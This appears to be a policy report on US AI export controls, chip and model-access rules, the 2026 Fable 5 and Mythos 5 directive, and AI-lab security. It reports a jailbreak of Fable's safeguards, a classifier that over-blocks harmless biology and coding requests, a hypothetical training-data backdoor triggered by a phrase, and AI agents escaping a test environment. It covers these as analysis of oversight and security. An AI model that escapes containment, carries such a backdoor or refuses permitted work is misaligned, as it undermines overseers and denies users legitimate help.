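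At 35% of their top speed, 758 chips can perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a fifth of the threshold in the European AI Act. Training DeepSeek's V3 on them would take nearly five months. The limit is therefore low enough to slow a frontier project at any one site. A company could rent fewer chips from each of several unrelated operators, but would struggle to run a single large training job across them. Sites that share their workloads count as one data centre under the rule.

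The exporter is responsible for identifying the end customers. If a data centre refuses to describe its checks on customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs authorisation, even if it had no part in importing them. Operators that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will judge applications case by case.

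The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or content for users of online shops and social media. The operator can use the chips only for that purpose, and the exporter has to report the arrangement. The exception protects a large business, but the same chips can also train language models, so BIS will depend on honest reports or access to the operator's records to detect misuse.

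Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved companies. The same rule makes it harder for a chip designer to order advanced chips from a foreign factory if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. Companies in Israel, a close American partner, can't use the "authorized" route.

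Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that Congress has not passed the bill, so it is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. The bureau may have had doubts itself, since its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

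BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips are going. BIS now reads this phrase to include a Chinese customer that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies to report themselves if they broke the requirement. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about past deals contestable. Companies that relied on the older advice have a fair complaint and may be slower to trust such advice in future.

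### Model weights, open and closed

The November 2026 rule removed the category for closed weights along with the rest of the diffusion rule, so an American laboratory does not need a licence specific to weights to send a closed model to a data centre abroad. General restrictions still apply, such as those on dealing with blacklisted companies and foreign military users. The government can also act on a single laboratory, as it did when it issued a directive to Anthropic in June 2026.

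Open weights have had a stronger exemption all along. American export rules generally do not cover published information, including research, openly available software and model weights, so a foreign user needs no licence to download open weights. A developer can therefore choose to take a model out of export control by publishing its weights.

The administration has defended that freedom. Its July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), states that the choice between open and closed release is "fundamentally" the developer's. The plan supports open models because start-ups can adapt them without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data can run them on their own computers, and researchers can examine them. The White House also thinks open models could become global standards, and wants those models to be American.

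IFP, a Washington think tank, advised the government in 2025 to keep models secure if their abilities favour attackers, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and to support open release of the rest. This distinction fits the evidence on copying better than a rule based on training compute does. An export licence is a poor way to enforce it, though, because licences cover particular recipients and publication reaches everyone at once. The government would need a power to prevent publication itself, which would probably face a free-speech challenge and would not stop Chinese developers from publishing.

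A control on closed weights would be more workable, because the laboratory knows where it sends its files. It could require good security at foreign data centres before the weights arrive. It would not restrain anyone who steals the weights, because theft bypasses the licensing process.

### Promoting exports while restricting them

Trump's July 2025 order on the "American AI technology stack" created a programme to sell complete AI packages abroad. Groups of companies propose combinations of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the Commerce Department selects some for diplomatic help and access to federal loans. The packages must still comply with export controls.

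An American package is closer to nuclear trade than a plain licence is, because the seller offers a long relationship and can attach conditions to it. It also conflicts with the November 2026 rule. A Malaysian or Brazilian data-centre company is a likely customer for such a package, but its chips now need a licence, while an American cloud company building in the same country can get them without one. This exemption may reduce diversion, since BIS can put more pressure on American firms than on foreign ones, but it also gives foreign governments that want their own computing capacity a reason to look for other suppliers.

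Congress may tighten the rules further through the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three measures in the Senate version. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports, the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chip Security Act targets smuggling. The administration has commented on the bills without endorsing them. According to Lau and colleagues, the bills gained momentum in November amid a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had investigated Megaspeed over possible chip smuggling and that nobody has accused Nvidia of such wrongdoing.

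The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to show whether they have gone to a forbidden place. One option is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a signal. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip was not in China. The industry's trade association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

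Inspectors could also visit the data centre. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a March 2026 version of the bill allows "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, recommends random or short-notice inspections like those used for nuclear sites. The criticism is sound, although the Commerce Department could probably set stricter terms when it applies the law.

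China has its own export controls. It has required licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, since 2023, and for several rare earth elements since April 2025. In October 2025 it announced rules, similar to the American foreign direct product rule, that would have reached some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi agreed a truce. China also restricts exports of some AI technology, including, since 2020, the personalised recommendation algorithms behind apps such as TikTok. BIS has just exempted much the same systems. After the remote-access rule came out, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

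### Have the chip controls worked?

The American government has approved far more chips for China than China has received. It approved 879,868 advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). That is about 46 times the 19,000 needed for the frontier training run described earlier. But Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each.

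Beijing was a large part of the reason, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese processors and withheld approval for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At the same assumed price, they would be worth $15 billion, almost twice what all customers with Chinese headquarters paid Nvidia in the quarter to July. Either the stock built up over several quarters or the estimate is too high. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, without giving a reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned.

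In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a serious training project if one company had them all. The wide range also shows how little BIS knows about where chips go after the first sale.

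Meanwhile, Chinese manufacturers are selling more chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman. He blames American controls for giving Chinese suppliers the opportunity. The controls surely helped them, but Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that the Chinese government would have protected them anyway. The number of chips is also a poor measure of computing power, since Huawei's are slower than Nvidia's best.

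Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Export controls have not stopped China from following closely, but they may have kept it from catching up. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. This is evidence that the controls burdened even a company whose later success critics cite to argue that they failed. Nobody can say how large the gap would have been without the controls, because American companies were also spending much more on computing power.

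### The satellite precedent

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and engineers from American companies helped investigate. Congress feared that their advice had improved China's missiles. In the 1998 defence bill it moved commercial satellites to the munitions list, which the State Department administers, with effect from March 1999. Exporting a communications satellite then required much the same kind of licence as exporting a fighter jet, even if the buyer was an ally.

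European manufacturers began to offer satellites without American parts, labelled "ITAR-free" after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The former congressman voted for the 1998 measure but now regards it as a mistake that led competitors to avoid American suppliers. He warns that the three chip bills would repeat that mistake.

The size of the damage is disputed. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, estimated that they lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year. In a government survey, space companies said export controls had lost them around $600 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The survey could have missed customers who never asked an American firm for a price. The larger estimate depends on how much of the market American firms would have kept without the rule, given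 that demand for satellites had slumped and European industry was consolidating. Some satellites labelled "ITAR-free" also turned out to contain controlled American components.

In 2013, Congress allowed the President to move most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, and the change took effect the next year. Congress kept the ban on exports to China. This suggests that lawmakers still thought it worth denying satellites to China but no longer worth treating allies as a similar risk.

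Nvidia is in a stronger position than the satellite makers were. Customers have no equally good alternative to its best chips, and it sells all it can make. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the November rule could cut the company's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, but Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, expected other buyers to take the chips. If she is right, the rule will cost Nvidia little until supply catches up with demand or Huawei can export in large numbers.

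The licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil carry the greatest risk of repeating the satellite mistake, because they burden customers the United States wants to keep. BIS could reduce the risk by deciding applications quickly and exempting local companies that accept inspections. It should also watch what those countries buy instead. The satellite rule stayed in force for 15 years, long enough for European suppliers to win customers who had no need to come back.

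## Deciding who may use the strongest models

Export rules sort customers by country, which is a crude way to handle a model that can find and exploit software flaws. An American criminal could misuse the model, and a British hospital could use it to repair its systems. For the strongest models, officials may have to decide who gets access at home as well as abroad, and in what order.

### Five ways to release a model

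| Choice | Who can use the model | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone who accepts the developer's terms | Wide benefit, and many people looking for faults | Attackers get the model on the same day as defenders |
| Staged release | Selected users first, everyone later | Time for defenders to repair software | Useful only until a rival releases a similar model |
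| Vetted users | People or organisations that pass a check | Fewer unknown customers | Small organisations may never qualify |
| Nationals only | Citizens, perhaps with permanent residents | A barrier to foreign states | Shuts out allies and foreign staff but not domestic criminals |
| Government first | State agencies before anyone else | Testing, and a head start for state networks | Delay, and favoured treatment for the state's own needs |

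A developer has these choices only while it keeps the weights private. It can combine them, for example by giving access to a model to government testers for a month, to power companies and banks for another month, and then to the public with extra safeguards.

The value of giving defenders a head start depends on how soon attackers can get an equally good model from another developer. Suppose defenders need 60 days to repair the flaws a new model finds. If the next developer is 90 days behind, a staged release can give them the full 60 days. If it is 20 days behind and plans an unrestricted release, attackers will have an equally good model after 20 days, and any further delay mostly hurts honest users.

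### Access to nuclear secrets and dangerous pathogens

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covers the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to produce energy. To see any of it, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after investigating their background and judging them trustworthy. Their work must also require that particular secret. An engineer cleared to work on reactor fuel can't get warhead drawings, which limits what any one spy can take. Neither check stops a trusted person whose job requires the secret, such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb and passed details of its design to the Soviet Union.

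The system became more open after Congress allowed private nuclear power. From 1955, a company could apply for a permit to see secret data on civilian uses of nuclear energy. The regulations listed what applicants had to show, including a potential use for the data in their business. Their staff still needed clearances.

The 1946 law was also an early "nationals only" rule. It cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, from American weapons information. In 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and Congress reopened the exchange of weapons information in 1958. Britain might have built a bomb even without the law, but the law did not prevent it, and it deprived the United States of some years of cooperation with a close ally.

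The rules on dangerous pathogens use nationality more sparingly. In a registered laboratory, anyone with access to a listed organism must pass an FBI check and renew it at least every three years. The law excludes fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions, among others. It also excludes nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents, but a French or Indian virologist can qualify.

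Companies that screen DNA orders check the sequence first. If it matches a known pathogen or toxin, they check who the customer is and why they want it. Many companies screen voluntarily, so a customer can look for a supplier that does not, or split an order among several. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

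An AI laboratory can't investigate every user of a public model, but it can screen every request and reserve closer checks for the few organisations that need an unrestricted version.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews of new models but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

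The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks, decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others.

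The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Public release comes after the partners' early access, and the order does not limit how long that access lasts.

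The partners are supposed to use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also says that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. The hospitals, banks and utilities are small and have few security staff, so they may benefit more from the repairs than from access to a model.

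The final clause of the order's section on frontier models states that the section does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the framework could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. It also warns that a government store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could attract attackers. The government also has an interest in using the most advanced models itself. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells security agencies to work with industry to make them widely available to their staff.

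The administration finished the framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but had still not published it in September. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" while technology companies offered their own ideas.

### Who checks the NSA, and who picks the partners?

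The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order does have several agencies develop the benchmark, and it requires the director to consult others before deciding. But they all work for the same President, and the people outside government who could find a technical error can't see the test.

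The government has a reasonable case for some secrecy. A published cyber test would guide attackers and let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. The order also lets agencies share assessments with developers. That helps a developer understand its own result, but it doesn't show whether a competitor's model got the same treatment.

The federation proposes that research centres already working for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while officials keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would offer a second technical opinion more than full independence.

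The NSA also has a conflict of interest that the proposal doesn't remove. It uses software flaws to spy, so it may want to keep some of the flaws that a new model finds secret instead of having them fixed. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals with an exploit that the agency had developed and lost.

The choice of trusted partners is easier to criticise. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Selection also has commercial value, because an early partner can find and repair its own flaws before competitors can. The federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Publishing them would reveal little about the cyber test, and the old permits for nuclear data show that a government can publish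 the conditions for access while keeping the information secret.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. In Freifeld's Reuters report, a person close to the company says the government had approved the release. But an unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause it (quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model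 disappear*). Both accounts could be true if one part of the government cleared the model and another objected.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available.

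The concern was a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. CNN learned that the report came from Amazon, and Anthropic later confirmed it (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

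Anthropic's description of the jailbreak changed slightly. On 12 June the company mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws that the model had found. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result.

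In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee, saying that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does such assessments. But Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the dispute was less about the quality of the safeguards than about how much risk to accept from a model with Mythos's abilities beneath them.

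On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on a list attached to his letter, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began to restore public access the next day.

According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, which draws on Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific and includes early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, a share of its computing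 power for government testing, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but blocks more harmless coding requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks.

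Blocking harmless requests is hard to avoid when harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the others. It will stop 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

### Was access to the model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The government does not publish these letters, which let officials act before a shipment leaves. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has often used them for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for particular Chinese customers, sometimes before it issues a public rule. Lutnick's letter was new in that it covered every foreign national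 in the world.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

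Both depend on the idea that a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the rules a long way. A disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code. A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights or the code. The regulations even exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source. BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

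The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on Fable's answers and so gains some of the technology without receiving any files. The Harvard essay treats this as too indirect to count, by analogy with object code. That is a fair reading of the existing rules, though distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code from object code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

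Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, which gave a court much less reason to decide whether BIS had the power to issue it. BIS can therefore still claim that power. In July, according to S&P Global, Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that bypass the process in Order 14409. The framework remains legally voluntary, but a developer that refuses to take part has good reason to expect a letter restricting its models.

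### Reactions abroad and among customers

Axios reports that the shutdown caused uncertainty among American allies, who lost some of their cyber capabilities as a result. Britain's position was especially awkward because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5, yet the directive treated British officials like any other foreign nationals. American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. On 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the US government about access for Project Glasswing's foreign partners.

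Some commentators outside government saw the episode as proof that a country should not depend on American models. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, made that case for India two days after the letter. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, criticised the government for using a mechanism designed for foreign adversaries to disable a model it had reviewed.

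Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagreed with the more alarmed readings of the directive. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), he argues that it may have been a legitimate or disproportionate response to a security concern, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The evidence supports him, since Americans lost access too and the government restored it within three weeks. But losing access to an American model is a problem for a foreign hospital or bank that relies on it, whether or not Washington intended the harm.

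Customers in the United States also had to reconsider their plans. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people using AI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that businesses either run open models themselves or avoid the newest models. Some of those open models are Chinese, so a rule meant to keep American AI from China could win customers for Chinese developers.

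*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who was unsympathetic to Anthropic. He said that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. He also recalled that American limits on exporting encryption software in the 1990s generally failed.

### Access tiers run by the companies

Anthropic had restricted access before the government intervened. It kept an earlier Mythos model from general release and gave it to selected partners so they could secure important software. It divided access to the new models the same way, giving Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and some customers dislike this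 retention.

OpenAI divided access similarly with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rated Astra "critical" for cyber security under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level, and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

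Both companies limit one dangerous ability and leave most other uses of the model open. This approach is more precise than a nationality rule and resembles the narrow rules on dangerous pathogens. A foreign electricity company can in principle qualify. But each company decides who qualifies, and it has reasons to favour large customers and business partners. An organisation it turns down has nowhere to appeal. The safeguards can also fail, and outsiders then depend on the company to report how serious the failure was.

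The government has started to take part in the selection. In June, at its request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but said it should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers". His objection has some merit, because officials could use access to reward friendly companies. But a developer choosing who gets access could also play favorites, and Congress can at least make the government publish its criteria.

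### How to recognise a bad access rule

An official can test whether a rule is too broad by comparing the people it excludes with its stated danger. Lutnick's letter warned of military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, but it excluded nearly every foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The 90-minute deadline widened the exclusion further, because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in that time and had to exclude both. The reported jailbreak also concerned Fable's safeguards, so it gave little reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. The government may have had another reason, such as concern about foreign partners, but it restored Mythos to American organisations first, which suggests that a narrower order had been possible.

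A rule is too vague if a developer can't tell whether it applies to a model or what would end the restriction. Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised this problem with the Commerce Department in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what the criteria and timetable were for lifting the licence requirement, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem before it received the department's letter. The terms on which the requirement was withdrawn don't set a standard for the next case, because a company can't measure what it means "to work diligently" with the government.

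Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models of concern in a temporary category on its public control list once it identifies the relevant technical features. Every developer would then see the same description. Officials could keep the detailed cyber tests secret and still publish what kind of ability triggers control, who decides and how a developer can challenge the decision.

Officials can find out whether a rule targets one company by running the same test on every comparable model. The members of Congress asked for such results. If Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit, a ban on foreign use of Fable 5 kept little from China. Restricting one company can still be fair, because the first developer to reach a dangerous level of ability will be the only one there for a while. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month, but that was a request,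 while Anthropic received a legal order. The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Given that history, even a justified order will look like retaliation unless officials test comparable models in the same way.

Procedural checks can expose some of these faults early. Kessler said that BIS did not put the letter through interagency review and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, might have asked about allies or the defenders using Mythos. There may be no time for such a review in an emergency, so Congress could let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after a few weeks unless other agencies approve it and the government publishes its reasons, with sensitive technical details removed.

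## Protecting AI laboratories from theft, infiltration and sabotage

Access rules only affect people who have to go through the laboratory to use a model. A spy who copies the weights can ignore those rules, and a saboteur inside the company may be able to alter a model before anyone else uses it. Officials who call frontier AI strategic therefore have to ask how well laboratories guard their models and whether the law requires them to.

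### What needs protecting, and from whom

Model weights are the most obvious target, because a thief gets a finished model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only chips and knowledge of the model's structure, which the weights may reveal. RAND also considers weights easier to guard than a laboratory's other secrets, because the files are large and most staff can use the weights through software without copying them.

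Training methods are harder to guard because people carry them in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identifies 44 ways to steal them. Experts consulted for the report thought that even weak attackers could steal them through people, such as from a careless conversation or conference talk. Better methods halve the compute needed to reach the same performance about every eight months, so a rival that steals two years of progress needs only an eighth as much.

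Some thefts are technically simple. According to American prosecutors, Google engineer Linwei Ding spent about a year pasting confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres into a notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

A saboteur might tamper with training data so that a model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Limits on outgoing data won't prevent this, because the saboteur doesn't have to take anything out of the laboratory. The laboratory therefore needs reliable records of who changed what. Attackers could also tamper with chips before delivery, cut a data centre's power or cooling, or bribe or threaten staff.

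The people with access include contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They could do this for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, but nobody took any model weights. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

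An AI model may also act like a hostile insider, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a test environment in July 2026. A laboratory can vet employees before hiring them, but it has to give a new model computing power and tools before it knows how the model will behave.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their advice to define five security levels (SLs) for model weights. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop.

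| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that limits copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
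| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

According to RAND, SL4 should stop the kind of operation that the leading states can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 should also stop the handful they care about most. A laboratory at SL4 therefore relies partly on not being a top priority for those states. It is more likely to become one as governments declare frontier AI vital to national security.

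Extra layers of security help much only if they fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer. If the layers fail independently, four let through one attempt in 10,000 and eight let through one in 100 million. But if one attempt in 1,000 gets through every layer by a shared weakness, such as an administrator who holds every key, four layers let through about 11 attempts in 10,000 and eight let through about 10. The laboratory would then gain more from dividing up the administrator's powers than from adding four layers.

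RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether laboratories should cut authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The levels are best read as informed judgement, since nobody has publicly tested them against real spies. The levels measure protection against theft, so a laboratory with a high level could still be open to sabotage.

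In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier laboratories and government partners, starts with the requirements that take years to plan, such as those for buildings and hardware. A laboratory that waits to plan until a model needs SL5 may therefore lack a suitable facility for it.

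### Where the laboratories stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis, puts frontier AI companies at roughly security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies do not publicly state their levels and that some model weights are still stored on researchers' laptops. If so, the laboratories concerned fail a basic SL2 requirement, even if their data centres are much better protected.

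In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it expects to be strong enough against most attackers. It recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of large research teams. But the company won't commit to meeting that standard on its own, because the developers with the weakest protections could then set the pace of AI development.

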